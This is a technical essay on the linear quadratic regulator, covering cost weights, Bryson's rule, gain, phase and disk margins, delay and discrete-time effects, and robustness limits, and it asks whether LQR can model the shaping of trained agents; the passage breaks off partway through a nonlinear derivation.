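# The Linear Quadratic Regulator as a Template for Learned Agents: Cost Weights, Stability Margins and the Limits of Linearity

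## Designing a feedback law from a weighted cost

The linear quadratic regulator (LQR) is a control engineering method for designing feedback, the rule a machine uses to correct itself as it runs. An engineer decides how heavily to penalize each kind of deviation from the target and each kind of correction, then calculates the rule with the lowest total penalty, called the cost. Rudolf Kalman published the theory in 1960, the same year as the Kalman filter, an estimation method now used in GPS receivers. Engineers have since used LQR on aircraft, chemical reactors and robots, and it is still standard in control courses.

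LQR is of interest for artificial agents because it connects an operator's choice of cost weights to guarantees about the resulting behaviour. The weights define a cost, the cost determines a feedback law, and theorems establish that the law is stable and tolerates known amounts of error in its own actions. People who train neural networks to act also pick an objective, but usually no theorem connects it to the behaviour that results. Whether LQR can serve as a formal model for shaping what learned agents do depends on what each step assumes and how much still holds when an assumption fails.

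### A pole on a motor

A pole one metre long stands on a hinge, and a motor in the hinge can turn it either way. The pole and motor together are the *plant*, the system under control. The *state*, written x, consists of the variables that, together with future actions, determine how the plant evolves. In this example they are the angle θ between the pole and the vertical, and the rate at which θ changes. The rate is needed because a pole that leans three degrees and is swinging back upright requires a different torque from one that leans three degrees and is falling. The *action*, or control input, written u, is the motor's torque. A *policy*, or control law, is a rule that maps states to actions, such as "push against the lean, and push harder the further the pole leans". When the policy runs on the plant, it sets the torque according to the state, and the torque then changes the state.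 Engineers call this circuit the *closed loop*. The upright position is the *setpoint*, the value that the policy tries to hold. The closed loop is *stable* if small deviations from the setpoint stay small and die out.

Dynamics are *linear* when every rate of change is a weighted sum of the state variables and the actions, so that doubling the starting state and all the actions doubles the whole motion. A real pole does not behave like this, since gravity pulls it over in proportion to the sine of its angle. Near the upright, however, the sine and the angle almost coincide. At 0.1 radians (about six degrees) they differ by less than 0.2 per cent; at one radian the linear version overstates gravity by nearly a fifth. Hespanha (2025), in *Advanced Undergraduate Topics in Control Systems Design*, sets an exercise on exactly such a pole, with a mass of one kilogram and a little friction. With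 his numbers the linear model reads

d²θ/dt² = 9.8 θ − 0.1 dθ/dt + u.

With the motor off, a lean in this model soon doubles about every quarter of a second. The plant is unstable, so any stability must come from the policy.

The better-known version of the problem puts the pole on a cart and allows only a horizontal push on the cart. Tedrake (2009), in *The Acrobot and Cart-Pole*, treats it the same way. He writes down the full equations, replaces them near the upright with linear ones, and checks that the linear system is controllable, meaning that some sequence of actions can take it from any state to any other in finite time. The system is controllable even though one force has to manage both the cart and the pole. But controllability only guarantees that there is a way back to the upright. There may be infinitely many, some gentle and slow, others quick and violent, and the engineer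 uses a cost function to choose among them.

### The one-state problem in full

A plant with a single state and a single action shows the whole method without matrices. Let

dx/dt = ax + bu,

where a is the rate at which a deviation grows by itself (positive for anything like the pole) and b, which is taken as positive, measures how strongly the action bites. The cost adds up two penalties over all future time:

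J = ∫ (qx² + ru²) dt.

The weight q sets the penalty on deviation and r the penalty on effort, and both are positive. Squaring penalizes equal deviations to the left and right equally, and it penalizes a deviation of two units four times as much as a deviation of one. A large action can drive the state to zero fast, as Lall points out in *Linear quadratic regulator*, but it takes more effort. A designer therefore cannot minimize both deviation and effort at once.

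The *value function* V(x) is the lowest total future cost obtainable from state x. Because the system is linear, doubling the starting state and every action doubles the trajectory and multiplies the cost by four, so V(x) = Px² for some number P. The derivation below finds P and the actions that achieve the lowest cost, using only completion of a square. It is the one-state case of a proof by Hespanha in *LQR/LQG Optimal Control*.

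Start with a quantity that no action can influence. Along any trajectory, the rate of change of Px² is 2Px(ax + bu). If the state starts at x₀ and eventually goes to zero, the integral of this rate over all time is the final value minus the initial one, that is −Px₀². The sum Px₀² + ∫ 2Px(ax + bu) dt is therefore zero whatever the actions were, and adding it to the cost changes nothing:

J = Px₀² + ∫ [qx² + ru² + 2Px(ax + bu)] dt.

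Now collect the terms that contain u. Since ru² + 2bPxu equals r(u + (bP/r)x)² − (b²P²/r)x², the cost becomes

J = Px₀² + ∫ (q + 2aP − b²P²/r) x² dt + ∫ r (u + (bP/r)x)² dt.

So far P could be any number. Choose it so that the first bracket vanishes:

2aP − (b²/r)P² + q = 0.

This is the *Riccati equation* of the problem. With P chosen this way, the actions affect only the last integral, which is never negative and equals zero when u = −(bP/r)x at every moment. The best policy is therefore u = −Kx with K = bP/r, and its cost is Px₀².

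The Riccati equation is a quadratic and has two roots. The larger one gives

K = (a + √(a² + qb²/r)) / b,

and putting this law into the plant leaves dx/dt = (a − bK)x = −√(a² + qb²/r) · x. The rate is negative, so the deviation dies out, as the derivation assumed it would. The smaller root flips the sign of the rate, the state runs away, and the assumption fails.

The proof shows that u = −Kx does at least as well as any other course of action that brings the state to zero, including nonlinear rules and action sequences computed in advance. An action signal that never brings the state to zero can't do better either, because its cost is infinite when q is above zero.

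With a = b = 1, q = 3 and r = 1, the Riccati equation becomes 2P − P² + 3 = 0. Its roots are 3 and −1, so P = 3 and K = 3. Without control, the deviation grows at rate 1; with this gain, it decays at rate 2. The total cost from a starting deviation of 1 is 3. As a check, any law u = −Kx with K above 1 costs (3 + K²)/(2(K − 1)) from the same start, which gives 3.5 for a gain of 2 and about 3.17 for a gain of 4. The minimum is rather flat, since raising the gain from 3 to 4 makes the deviation decay 50% faster and increases the cost by less than 6%.

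The formula for K depends on the two weights only through their ratio, q/r. Raising q to 300 and r to 100 multiplies every cost, including P, by a hundred and leaves K at 3. Murray (2010) uses the same freedom in *Optimization-Based Control* when he puts a factor of one half in front of the cost to simplify his algebra. A weight of 300 therefore has no meaning without the other weight. Their ratio is the amount of squared effort the operator will accept to remove one unit of squared deviation.

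Because of the square root, the rate changes slowly with the ratio q/r. When q/r is large, making the loop ten times faster takes a ratio a hundred times larger, and Hespanha warns that in practice only large changes in the weight have a significant effect. As q shrinks towards zero on an unstable plant, K approaches 2a/b rather than zero, which turns growth at rate a into decay at rate a. This limiting gain brings the state back with the least possible control effort, so even a very small weight on deviation is enough to stabilize the plant.

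This breaks down when q = 0. Doing nothing then minimizes the cost, because zero effort gives zero cost, but the state grows without limit. Hespanha gives the same reason for requiring, in the general case, that every unstable motion of the plant show up in the cost; otherwise the cost could be very small "even though the state might be exploding". Such conditions rule out weights that miss an unstable motion, but not weights that leave out something the operator cares about and the plant keeps bounded.

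### Several states and a finite horizon

With more than one state or action, x and u become lists of numbers and the weights become tables. The plant is dx/dt = Ax + Bu, the cost is J = ∫ (xᵀQx + uᵀRu) dt, and the value function is V = xᵀPx. The same completion of the square goes through, with matrices in place of numbers:

AᵀP + PA − PBR⁻¹BᵀP + Q = 0, with u = −Kx and K = R⁻¹BᵀP.

Standard software solves this in one command. If the actions can reach every state, and Q and R are both positive definite (every nonzero deviation and every nonzero action adds to the cost), the resulting gain makes the closed loop stable, so the engineer does not have to search for a stabilising gain separately. This holds whether or not the plant is stable without control, according to lecture notes from the University of Texas at Arlington.

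The matrix case also shows how much of the behaviour comes from the plant rather than the weights. Murray works through a double integrator, in effect a frictionless cart pushed along a line by a force. Suppose the cost puts a weight of q² on position, 1 on force and none on velocity. Solving the Riccati equation gives a force of −q times the position minus √(2q) times the velocity. The law brakes the cart even though velocity has no weight, because a cart that arrives too fast overshoots, and the resulting position error adds to the cost. The operator's choice of q sets how fast the cart responds, but the damping ratio is always 0.707, which Murray calls a good tradeoff between a quick response and overshoot.

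Tedrake observes that under LQR the cart-pole often has to move violently away from the target before it can reach it. To go right, the cart must first go left so that the pole tips to the right. This detour raises the current penalty but lowers the total over all future time, which is what LQR minimizes. The behavior would be hard to predict from the weights on cart position and pole angle alone.

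For a task that ends at a fixed time T, the cost runs only to T and adds a penalty on the final state, and P becomes a function of time. Murray derives the equation −dP/dt = AᵀP + PA − PBR⁻¹BᵀP + Q, which the designer solves backwards from the final penalty. The gain K(t) then changes as T approaches. In the example with K = 3 and no final penalty, the gain is still 2.79 one second before the end and 1.84 half a second before. It reaches zero at the end, because control effort in the last instant adds to the cost without reducing any later state error. The same method applies to following a planned path. In DFKI RIC Underactuated Lab's *Time Varying Linear Quadrativ Regulator (TVLQR)*, the designer linearises the plant around each point of the path, so A and B also vary with time, and the law corrects the planned action by K(t) times the deviation from the plan.

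### Where the weights come from

Everything so far takes Q and R as given. Both are usually diagonal, with one number for each state variable and one for each action, and a larger number keeps the corresponding variable smaller. They need not be diagonal, because a cost can also penalise a combination of variables. Lecture slides from the Technion, which describe the design as "the art of tradeoffs", give an example with two regulated levels. The cost penalises the deviation of each level, the control effort, and the rate at which the two levels diverge.

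Engineers make a first guess at the weights with *Bryson's rule*, which sets each weight to one over the square of the largest acceptable value of its variable. A deviation or an action at its limit then contributes exactly 1 to the cost, whatever the units. Suppose the state of the one-state plant with a = b = 1 should stay within 0.1 and its action within 5. The rule gives q = 1/0.01 = 100 and r = 1/25 = 0.04. The ratio q/r is 2,500, so K = 1 + √2,501, or about 51.

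Murray applies the rule to an aircraft that hovers on its engine thrust, like the Harrier jump jet. He treats a sideways error of one centimetre as equivalent to a height error of ten centimetres. Because the rule squares the limits, the sideways error gets a hundred times the weight of the height error. In his simulation the aircraft moved sideways much faster than it had with equal weights, but it also oscillated a little and the law required rather large forces.

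It is normal for a variable to exceed the limits used in Bryson's rule, because they only set the weights in the cost and are not enforced as constraints. For the pole on its motor, suppose the largest acceptable lean is 0.1 radians, the largest acceptable torque is 5 newton-metres, and the speed of the lean has no weight. The Riccati equation then gives a torque of 60.8 times the lean plus 10.9 times its speed, against the direction of fall. If the pole starts at rest with a lean of 0.1 radians, the law immediately calls for 6.1 newton-metres, which is above the limit. Raising the weight on torque, r, from 0.04 to 0.066 lowers the initial torque to 5.0 newton-metres, but it also slows the rate at which the deviation dies out from 5.5 to 5.0 per second.

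Designers ordinarily choose Q and R, compute the controller, simulate it, compare the result with the specifications, and start again with other weights, as described in notes from syscop, a German control laboratory. The method that Murray takes from Bryson and Ho's textbook starts with the inverse squares and then adjusts the weights by trial and error. Wolfram's software documentation still recommends basing the starting values on maximum admissible values and describes good design as iterative.

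The meaning of the weights is less clear after a few rounds of this tuning. Under Bryson's rule, r = 0.066 would stand for a torque limit of about 3.9 newton-metres, but the operator wanted a limit of 5 and found by simulation that the weight corresponding to 3.9 produces it. The weight no longer represents the acceptable torque and is just a parameter to adjust until the controller behaves as wanted. Hespanha notes that Bryson's rule became "obsolete" once engineers learned to choose the weights systematically to give the loop a desired response at each frequency. He also remarks that LQR controllers are generally so good that people use them without caring about the energy-like quantity that the cost measures. That recommends LQR to engineers, but it is also a warning against inferring an agent's goals from its cost function, because the cost that produced a good controller may never have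 been what the operator cared about.

In *A Tour of Reinforcement Learning*, Recht (2018) argues that engineers are usually given the plant but are free to choose the cost, so it makes sense to pick one that makes the problem easy to solve. A quadratic cost is convex, and when zero-mean random shocks disturb a linear plant, they raise the lowest achievable cost without changing the best control law. These are good mathematical reasons to use a quadratic cost, but they don't show that operators' dislike of a deviation grows with its square. Recht himself says that designing costs "tends to be an art form in engineering".

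### Policies that come from training

Instead, many agents now get their policies by training a neural network, a function with many adjustable parameters. The network takes the state or sensor readings as input and outputs an action. Training adjusts the parameters, most commonly using a reward or a set of demonstrations.

In *reinforcement learning*, an agent receives a number called the reward at each step and is trained to maximize the total. Recht describes the field as optimal control with unknown dynamics. The learner chooses a policy, runs it in a simulator or on the real machine, records the states, actions and rewards, then changes the policy and repeats, preferably using few trials. In REINFORCE, one of the simplest algorithms, the policy picks its actions partly at random. After each run, the algorithm shifts the parameters to make the actions taken more probable in proportion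 to the reward that followed. It never needs equations for the plant. Other methods estimate the value function from experience, or fit a model of the plant to the data and plan with it. According to Recht, the "deep" versions of these methods are conceptually the same and only replace a simpler function with a neural network, although convergence proofs may no longer apply.

Control theory and reinforcement learning describe much the same thing in different words. Course slides from the University of Toronto match "control" with "action" and "optimal cost-to-go" with "optimal value function". If the plant is linear and the reward is −(qx² + ru²), the reinforcement learner faces the LQR problem, and the best policy it can learn is u = −Kx. This is why the University of Washington's *LQR* presents the regulator as perhaps the simplest decision problem with continuous states and actions.

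Multiplying every LQR weight by 100 leaves the feedback law unchanged, but training can be far more sensitive to changes that should be harmless. Recht gives the example of a reward between 0 and 1. Subtracting a million from it at every step does not change the ranking of all policies, yet a search algorithm that relies on sampled rewards then takes about a million times as long. A trained policy therefore depends on the algorithm and how long it ran, as well as on the written objective.

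*Imitation learning* trains a network without a reward, using recordings of a demonstrator, either a person or an existing controller, performing the task. The recordings pair each state with the action the demonstrator took, and training adjusts the network to match those actions as closely as possible. The demonstrator's goal stays implicit. Suppose the demonstrator is the law u = −3x and the recordings cover deviations between −1 and 1. A well-trained network will reproduce a slope of about −3 in that range. At a deviation of 5, the recordings don't constrain the network's output, which depends instead on the architecture and the training procedure.

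The comparison with LQR then looks as follows.

| | LQR | Trained neural network |
|---|---|---|
| Model of the plant | Linear equations, known before the design starts | Often none; runs in a simulator or on the real plant, or recordings |
| Objective | Quadratic cost with weights Q and R | Almost any reward, or agreement with demonstrations |
| Form of the policy | u = −Kx, a single matrix | A nonlinear function with many parameters |
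| What the designer can prove | Lowest possible cost and a stable closed loop, both for the linear model | In general nothing from training alone; test runs measure performance |

The approach in the right-hand column applies to a wider range of problems. No matrix K can be used to drive a car through traffic from camera images, and no one can write down linear equations for a conversation. The last row shows the drawback of this approach, which is why we ask whether something like the left-hand column could be carried over.

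A formal template for shaping learned agents would have to meet three requirements. First, the specification must be readable, so that a person can tell from the weights, at least roughly, what the agent will trade for what. LQR does this well while the weights are still Bryson's inverse squares, and less well once they have been retuned. Second, the policy must be optimal for that specification, or close to it by a known amount, because otherwise the weights may not describe how the agent behaves. For a linear plant with a measured state, completing the square proves that the LQR policy is optimal. Training a network provides no such proof. Third, the closed loop must tolerate error, since every model is a little wrong and no network outputs exactly the action that the theory prescribes. LQR tolerates some errors unusually well. With one input and the cost used above, the loop stays stable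 when every action is multiplied by any constant factor greater than one half.

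## Gain and phase margins: what LQR guarantees and why

A motor that delivers 80% of the commanded torque multiplies every action by 0.8. US military specifications for flight control systems required stability margins to cover modelling errors, wear, manufacturing tolerances and faulty calibration, as Lehtomaki, Sandell and Athans (1980) recount in *Robustness Results in LQG Based Multivariable Control Designs*.

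The *gain margin* is the range of constant factors by which the action can be multiplied without making the closed loop unstable. For the one-state plant with a = b = 1 and K = 3, multiplying the action by g gives the closed loop dx/dt = (1 − 3g)x. The deviation dies out for every g above 1/3, with no upper limit, because in this model a stronger correction only brings the state back faster.

The *phase margin* is how far corrections can lag behind a deviation that swings back and forth before the closed loop becomes unstable. Engineers express this lag as an angle, with 360 degrees for one full swing, so the same angle means a shorter delay when the deviation swings faster. A lag of 60 degrees is a sixth of a second for a deviation that swings once a second, and a sixtieth of a second for one that swings ten times a second.

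### The return difference

To find both margins, cut the loop at the action. Feed a sine wave with a frequency of ω radians per second into the plant, and work out the action that the law would send back. It is a sine wave of the same frequency, with a different size and timing, and a single complex number describes both changes. For the one-state plant the returned wave is −L(jω) times the original, where

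L(s) = bK/(s − a)

and j is the square root of −1. If L(jω) = −1 at some frequency, the returned wave exactly replaces the original. The closed loop can then keep up an oscillation by itself, which puts it on the border between stable and unstable.

An error that multiplies the action by f moves this border to fL(jω) = −1. Lecture notes from MIT, *Robustness to Modeling Errors* (2026), explain why checking for such steady oscillations is enough. As the error grows from zero, the motions of the closed loop change continuously, so a motion that dies out must become a steady oscillation before it can grow. The argument requires that the error not change the number of unstable motions in the plant itself.

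What matters, then, is how close L comes to −1. The distance is |1 + L|, and engineers call 1 + L the *return difference*, since it is the original wave minus the returned one. For the one-state plant,

|1 + L(jω)|² = (ω² + (bK − a)²) / (ω² + a²).

The numerator expands to ω² + a² + b²K² − 2abK. Substituting P = rK/b into the Riccati equation gives b²K² − 2abK = qb²/r, and therefore

|1 + L(jω)|² = 1 + (qb²/r) / (ω² + a²).

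The last term is never negative, so |1 + L| is at least 1 at every frequency. As ω varies, L(jω) traces the *Nyquist curve* in the complex plane. For LQR, this curve stays outside the disc of radius 1 around −1.

Both margins follow from the fact that the curve never enters the disc of radius 1 around −1. As the gain factor g moves away from 1, the loop can lose stability only when the curve passes through −1/g. For any g above 1/2, that point lies between −2 and 0, inside the disc. As a lag φ grows from zero, the loop can lose stability only when the curve passes through a certain point at distance 2 sin(φ/2) from −1. This distance is less than 1 for every lag below 60 degrees, so that point is also inside the disc. An LQR loop with one action therefore tolerates any gain factor above 1/2, or any lag below 60 degrees.

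Kalman proved the inequality for one action and any number of states. Lehtomaki and colleagues add that, conversely, a stabilising law u = −Kx that satisfies the inequality is optimal for some quadratic cost. With a = b = 1, the gain K = 1.5 stabilises the plant, but |1 + L| is only 0.5 at zero frequency, which violates the inequality, so no choice of weights produces this gain. The closed loop stays stable only if the gain is multiplied by a factor above 2/3.

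The proof works for any positive q and r, so the guarantee is the same whether the operator chooses the weights well or badly. The margins are therefore no evidence that the cost describes what the operator wants. The proof also assumes that the control law acts on the true state. Doyle showed in *Guaranteed Margins for LQG Regulators* that no margin is guaranteed when the law acts on an estimate instead.

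For K = 3, |L| equals 1 at ω = √8, where the phase margin is 70.5 degrees, above the guaranteed 60 degrees. As q shrinks towards zero, K approaches 2, the smallest safe factor approaches 1/2 and the phase margin approaches 60 degrees, so no better guarantee could hold for all plants and weights.

The infinite upper limit on the gain is less reliable. In the model, L falls off in proportion to 1/ω at high frequencies, but Lehtomaki and colleagues point out that in physical systems it always falls off at least as fast as 1/ω². Suppose the motor in the one-state example responds through two successive lags of 10 milliseconds each, which the model ignores. The law with K = 3 then tolerates gain factors up to about 65, while a law with K = 101 tolerates factors only up to 1.94.

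### Gain and phase errors together

Real errors usually change the strength and timing of an action together, and large gain and phase margins do not guarantee that a loop will stay stable when both change at once. Seiler, Packard and Gahinet (2020), in *An Introduction to Disk Margins*, analyse a loop that stays stable if its gain alone rises by a factor of up to 3.6, or if its phase alone lags by up to 29.1 degrees. But a 23% gain increase combined with a 23-degree lag brings it to the edge of instability.

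They therefore let f be any complex number in the set

f = (1 + ½(1 − σ)δ) / (1 − ½(1 + σ)δ), with |δ| < α.

The number α sets the size of the allowed error. The skew σ determines whether the set leans towards increases in gain (positive σ) or decreases (negative σ). For a chosen σ, the *disk margin* is the largest α for which the closed loop stays stable for every f in the set. It equals one divided by the largest value of |1/(1 + L) + (σ − 1)/2| over all frequencies. The disk margin converts into gain limits as follows:

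lowest safe factor = (2 − α(1 − σ)) / (2 + α(1 + σ))

highest safe factor = (2 + α(1 − σ)) / (2 − α(1 + σ)).

With σ = 0, a disk margin of 2/3 allows the gain to halve or double. In the example above, the disk margin is 0.46, which guarantees stability for gain factors between 0.63 and 1.59 and for lags up to 25.8 degrees. These ranges are narrower than the separate gain and phase margins, but the disk margin also guarantees stability for every combination of gain and phase changes in the set.

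For σ = 1, the disk margin is the smallest distance between the Nyquist curve and −1, which the LQR inequality bounds. Setting α = 1 gives a lowest gain factor of 1/2 and no upper limit. The set then contains all complex numbers with real part above 1/2, so a gain factor g and a lag φ are safe together whenever g cos φ exceeds 1/2. If the motor delivers only 60% of the commanded action, the guarantee covers lags up to about 34 degrees, compared with 60 degrees at full gain.

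Seiler and colleagues consider simultaneous gain and phase errors especially important when a computer searches a rich class of controllers, because the search may improve each margin separately while making the loop less robust to both errors at once. Neural networks are a very rich class, and some methods for training neural network controllers impose a disk margin for this reason.

### Several actions at once

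With several actions, each may have its own error. This problem became urgent in 1975, after two disappointing applications of linear quadratic design described in Safonov and Fan's (1997) editorial for the *Special Issue on Multivariable Stability Margin*. A controller for a Trident submarine made it surface unexpectedly in simulations of moderately rough seas. A study of the F-8C Crusader aircraft ended with a call for "common sense pragmatic techniques" to modify the theoretical design. Both controllers relied on estimated states, so the theorems that followed did not fully cover them.

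P. K. Wong, a student at MIT, proved in 1975 that LQR with a measured state stays stable when all its actions are scaled at once, each by its own factor above 1/2. *Gain and phase margin for multiloop LQG regulators* (Safonov and Athans, 1977) extended the result to phase lags of up to 60 degrees in every action. Its theorem also covers errors that are nonlinear or vary over time.

These guarantees require R to be diagonal, so that the cost penalises each action separately. Kashyap and Lessard (2023) give a short modern proof in *Guaranteed Stability Margins for Decentralized Linear Quadratic Regulators*. They collect the errors in a matrix Δ, which may depend on frequency, and show that the closed loop stays stable if Δ\*R + RΔ − R is positive definite at every frequency, where Δ\* is the conjugate transpose of Δ. When R and Δ are both diagonal, this means that the real part of each action's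 error factor must exceed 1/2.

When R has off-diagonal entries, the condition no longer splits into one condition per action, and the margin for a single action can be arbitrarily small. Lehtomaki and colleagues proved this with a family of plants. In one of them, the second action affects the first state a thousand times as strongly as the first action does, and losing 1% of the second action makes the loop unstable. An off-diagonal R penalises combinations of actions, so the margins apply to those combinations rather than to individual motors, where real faults occur.

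The same paper contains an example that favours LQR. Two states each decay at rate 1 without control. The first responds to u₁ + 50u₂ and the second to u₂. The simple law u₁ = −x₁, u₂ = −x₂ doubles both decay rates, and the loop stays stable however much either action is reduced or increased. But if slightly more than 8% of u₁ leaks into u₂ with its sign reversed, the loop becomes unstable. The LQR law u₁ = −x₁ + 50x₂, u₂ = −x₂ gives the same two decay rates, and no amount of this leakage destabilises it. Comparing decay rates or testing one action at a time would not reveal this difference.

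Kashyap and Lessard studied several controllers that each have access to only part of the state, as in a formation of drones. The usual margins still hold if each action directly affects only its own drone and the cost contains no term that couples the effort of different drones. When they added either kind of coupling to a small example, the gain margin shrank, in some cases severely.

Constraints can also remove the standard guarantee. *Safe Stabilizing Linear Feedback* (2026) derives the best linear law that stabilises a plant and keeps it within a safety limit. The limit fixes part of the action, and LQR optimises only the rest. The usual margins therefore do not apply to the whole action, and the paper develops a separate controller with certified margins.

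Engineers still rely on the standard result where its assumptions hold. *Wing Rock Modeling and Control for Flight-Critical Systems* (2026) compares LQR with backstepping, a method that builds a control law one state at a time. The two have equally large margins in the case studied, but only LQR guarantees margins at every flight condition a production design must cover. The guarantee applies to the actions, not to the sensors. Because the design also estimates disturbances from the measured yaw rate, a sensor that overstated this rate by a factor of more than about 40 would destabilise the loop.

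### Delay

A constant delay of τ seconds produces a lag of ωτ radians, so it affects fast oscillations more than slow ones. To find the longest safe delay in the one-state example, divide the phase margin, in radians, by the frequency at which |L| = 1. With a = b = r = 1 the results are:

| Weight q | Gain K | Smallest safe factor | Phase margin | Longest safe delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| close to 0 | 2 | 1/2 | 60.0° | 0.60 s |
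| 3 | 3 | 1/3 | 70.5° | 0.44 s |
| 2,500 | 51 | 1/51 | 88.9° | 0.030 s |
| 9,999 | 101 | 1/101 | 89.4° | 0.015 s |

As q rises, the gain and phase margins both improve, but the loop tolerates much less delay. If the policy were a neural network that needed 20 milliseconds to compute each action, the loop with K = 101 would be unstable despite having the best gain and phase margins, while the loop with K = 3 would be stable and could tolerate much more delay.

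Bryson's rule gave the ratio q/r of 2,500 earlier, from a deviation limit of 0.1 and an action limit of 5. Although neither limit refers to delay, the resulting controller can tolerate at most 30 milliseconds of it. With its original Bryson weights, the motor-driven pole has a phase margin of 64 degrees and can tolerate a longer delay, about a tenth of a second. The motor could also lose 83% of its torque before the pole fell.

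MIT recommends penalising the action in proportion to the uncertainty about the plant. The weight r then reflects both this uncertainty and how much the operator wants to limit control effort, which makes it harder to infer the operator's preferences from r.

### Errors inside the plant model

The gain margin covers an error that multiplies the whole action. A wrong coefficient elsewhere in the plant is a different matter, as Zhang and Fu (1996) warned in *A revisit to the gain and phase margins of linear quadratic regulators*. Chen (2014), in *On the Robustness of the Linear Quadratic Regulator via Perturbation Analysis*, works through their main example. The plant has two states:

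dx₁/dt = u

dx₂/dt = k(u − x₁).

The designer believes that k = 1. The cost is the integral of ((√(2ρ) − ρ)x₁ + ρx₂)² + u², where ρ is a positive number that the designer can choose. The optimal law is

u = −(ρ + 2√ρ)x₁ + ρx₂.

If the model is right, both motions of the closed loop die out at rate √ρ. Now let k differ from 1 while the law stays the same. The motions then follow the roots of

s² + (ρ + 2√ρ − ρk)s + ρk = 0,

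and the loop is stable only if the coefficient of s is positive, which means that k must stay below 1 + 2/√ρ. With ρ = 10,000, this coefficient is 10,200 − 10,000k. The damping is a small difference between two large numbers, and an error of 2% in k wipes it out. Yet the same loop stays stable when the whole action is multiplied by any positive factor.

The example is consistent with the inequality. At high frequencies L is approximately (10,200 − 10,000k)/s, so a 1% error in k has the same effect on fast motions as halving every action. The theorem guarantees stability despite large errors in the action, but a small error in a coefficient can amount to a large error in the action. Zhang and Fu expect this problem in most practical systems, because engineers can't freely choose which state variables to measure.

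Chen objects that the theorem of Lehtomaki and colleagues does not cover the example. The theorem requires either a positive definite Q or a plant with no motion on the border of stability, and the example meets neither condition. Chen is correct, but meeting the first condition does not remove the problem. Adding a weight of 1 to each state makes Q positive definite, and the tolerated error in k remains almost exactly 2%.

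Chen's other suggestion, using the same weight ρ for both states with no cross term, helps much more. The law then tolerates an increase in k of more than 140%, however large ρ becomes. The fragility thus comes from the particular weights together with the plant, and the standard margins do not reveal it.

Soroka and Shaked published a similar case in 1984, which Chen also analyses. Their plant is stable without any control and has two states that respond equally to one action. When the weight on effort is one millionth, the closed loop becomes unstable if the response of the first state alone falls by 4.7%. If both responses fall by the same percentage, the error is an ordinary gain error and the usual margin applies.

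Zhang and Fu also proposed a remedy, a more elaborate controller that they said would tolerate arbitrarily large errors in k. Holmberg (2001) showed in *Comments on "A Revisit to the Gain and Phase Margins of Linear Quadratic Regulators"* that this controller fails even when k is exactly 1. It appears to cancel an unstable motion of the plant, but the motion remains, and a disturbance between the plant's two stages makes a state grow without limit.

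Zhang and Fu accepted the criticism and published a corrected version, though their original example was not in dispute. The corrected version can tolerate any chosen error in k, but it adds a slowly decaying motion to the closed loop, which gets slower as the required tolerance grows. For ρ = 10,000 and a tolerance of 100%, the added motion dies out at a rate of about 1 per second, whereas the original motions die out at 100 per second.

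### Discrete time

Computers and trained policies act in steps, holding each action until the next. Without control, the deviation of a plant with x⁺ = 2x + u doubles at every step, where x⁺ is the state one step later. The cost is now the sum of qx² + ru² over all steps, and the value function is again Px². With r = 1 and q close to zero, minimising u² + P(2x + u)² over u gives u = −2Px/(1 + P), with a total cost of 4Px²/(1 + P). This must equal Px², so P = 3 and K = 1.5.

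If a factor g multiplies the action, the next state is (2 − 1.5g)x, so the deviation shrinks only when g lies between 2/3 and 2. Both limits are worse than in continuous time, where the upper one is infinite. The upper limit is finite here because an action that is too strong lasts for the whole step and pushes the state past the target, leaving it farther away than it started. A large q raises K towards 2, which moves the safe range to between 1/2 and 3/2.

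For a plant that multiplies its deviation by a at each step, with a above 1 and q close to zero, the LQR action can safely be scaled by factors between a/(a + 1) and a/(a − 1). At a = 1.1 the range is 0.52 to 11. At a = 10 it is 0.91 to 1.11, so an error of 12% in the action can make the system unstable. This limit comes from the plant rather than from LQR. For any stabilizing gain K, the highest safe factor is (a + 1)/(a − 1) times the lowest, so a different gain can shift the range but cannot change the ratio between its limits.

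Acting more often widens the safe range of gains. Without control, the deviation of the continuous plant dx/dt = x + u grows by a factor of 2.72 in one second and 1.11 in a tenth of a second. With q close to zero, acting ten times a second instead of once widens the safe range from between 0.73 and 1.58 times the LQR gain to between 0.52 and 10.5 times. Postlethwaite (2000) likewise says in the email *Re: question about robustness of LQR controllers* that the margins approach those of continuous time as the sampling rate rises.

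For plants with several states, *Guaranteed stability margins for the discrete-time linear quadratic optimal regulator* (Shaked, 1986) derives guarantees that depend on each system's matrices. No pair of numbers like 1/2 and 60 degrees holds for every discrete-time design.

*Disc margins of the discrete-time LQR and its application to consensus problem* (2012) proves that low-gain feedback can make the disk margin as large as desired for a plant that does not grow exponentially. For example, when a = 1, the next state is (1 − gK)x, so the loop is stable for every gain factor g between 0 and 2/K. A smaller K therefore tolerates a larger gain error, but the deviation takes longer to die out.

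## Nonlinear dynamics: which assumptions the margins depend on

The proofs of the LQR margins assume a linear plant, but most plants that trained policies control are nonlinear. Wings stall, motors reach their torque limits, and the effect of gravity on a pole varies with the sine of its lean angle. Whether a margin still holds depends on where the nonlinearity occurs.

A plant can be nonlinear in its state but linear in its action. The pole on its motor is nonlinear in its state because gravity's torque depends on the sine of the lean angle, but it is linear in its action because one newton-metre of motor torque adds the same angular acceleration at every lean. The policy can also be linear, like u = −Kx, or nonlinear, like most neural networks. In LQR, the best of all possible policies turns out to be linear, so the method doesn't need to assume a linear policy.

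For the margins, linearity in the action matters far more than the other two. Engineers call a plant *control-affine* if they can write it as

dx/dt = f(x) + g(x)u,

where f, the *drift*, is what the plant does by itself and g is how strongly the action bites at each state. Both may curve in any way. Among the examples in Glad (2009), *Control of Nonlinear Systems*, are an aircraft with nonlinear drag, a body spinning in space, and a heat exchanger with the flow rate as its action. The temperature T in the heat exchanger follows dT/dt = −2T + uT + u, so the same change in flow does twice as much at T = 1 as at T = 0.

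Some plants are control-affine only after their state and action are redefined. For example, a pendulum with adjustable length becomes control-affine if the length is part of the state and the action is the speed at which the length changes. A gain margin then covers a winch that changes the length too slowly, but not one that stops at the wrong length.

### The theorem and its proof

Glad (1984), in *On the gain margin of nonlinear and optimal regulators*, proved that a wide class of optimal control laws for nonlinear plants tolerate any increase in gain and any decrease down to half the original gain. Tsitsiklis and Athans (1983), in *Guaranteed Robustness Properties of Multivariable, Nonlinear, Stochastic Optimal Regulators*, started from an earlier conference version of his result, which was limited to plants with one action, no random disturbances and no lags. They removed all three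 restrictions and also recovered the 60-degree phase margin. Their theorem requires a control-affine plant, a cost that penalises the square of the action, a policy that reads the full state, and a value function V that is smooth, meaning it has a well-defined slope everywhere.

With one action, the proof takes a few lines. Let the cost be ∫ [l(x) + ru²] dt, where l is any penalty that is positive away from the target, and write V′ for the slope of V. At each moment the controller pays l + ru² per second, while the remaining cost V changes at the rate V′(f + gu). The sum of the two cannot be negative, since otherwise there would be a cheaper way to the target than the cheapest one. For the best action the sum is zero, so

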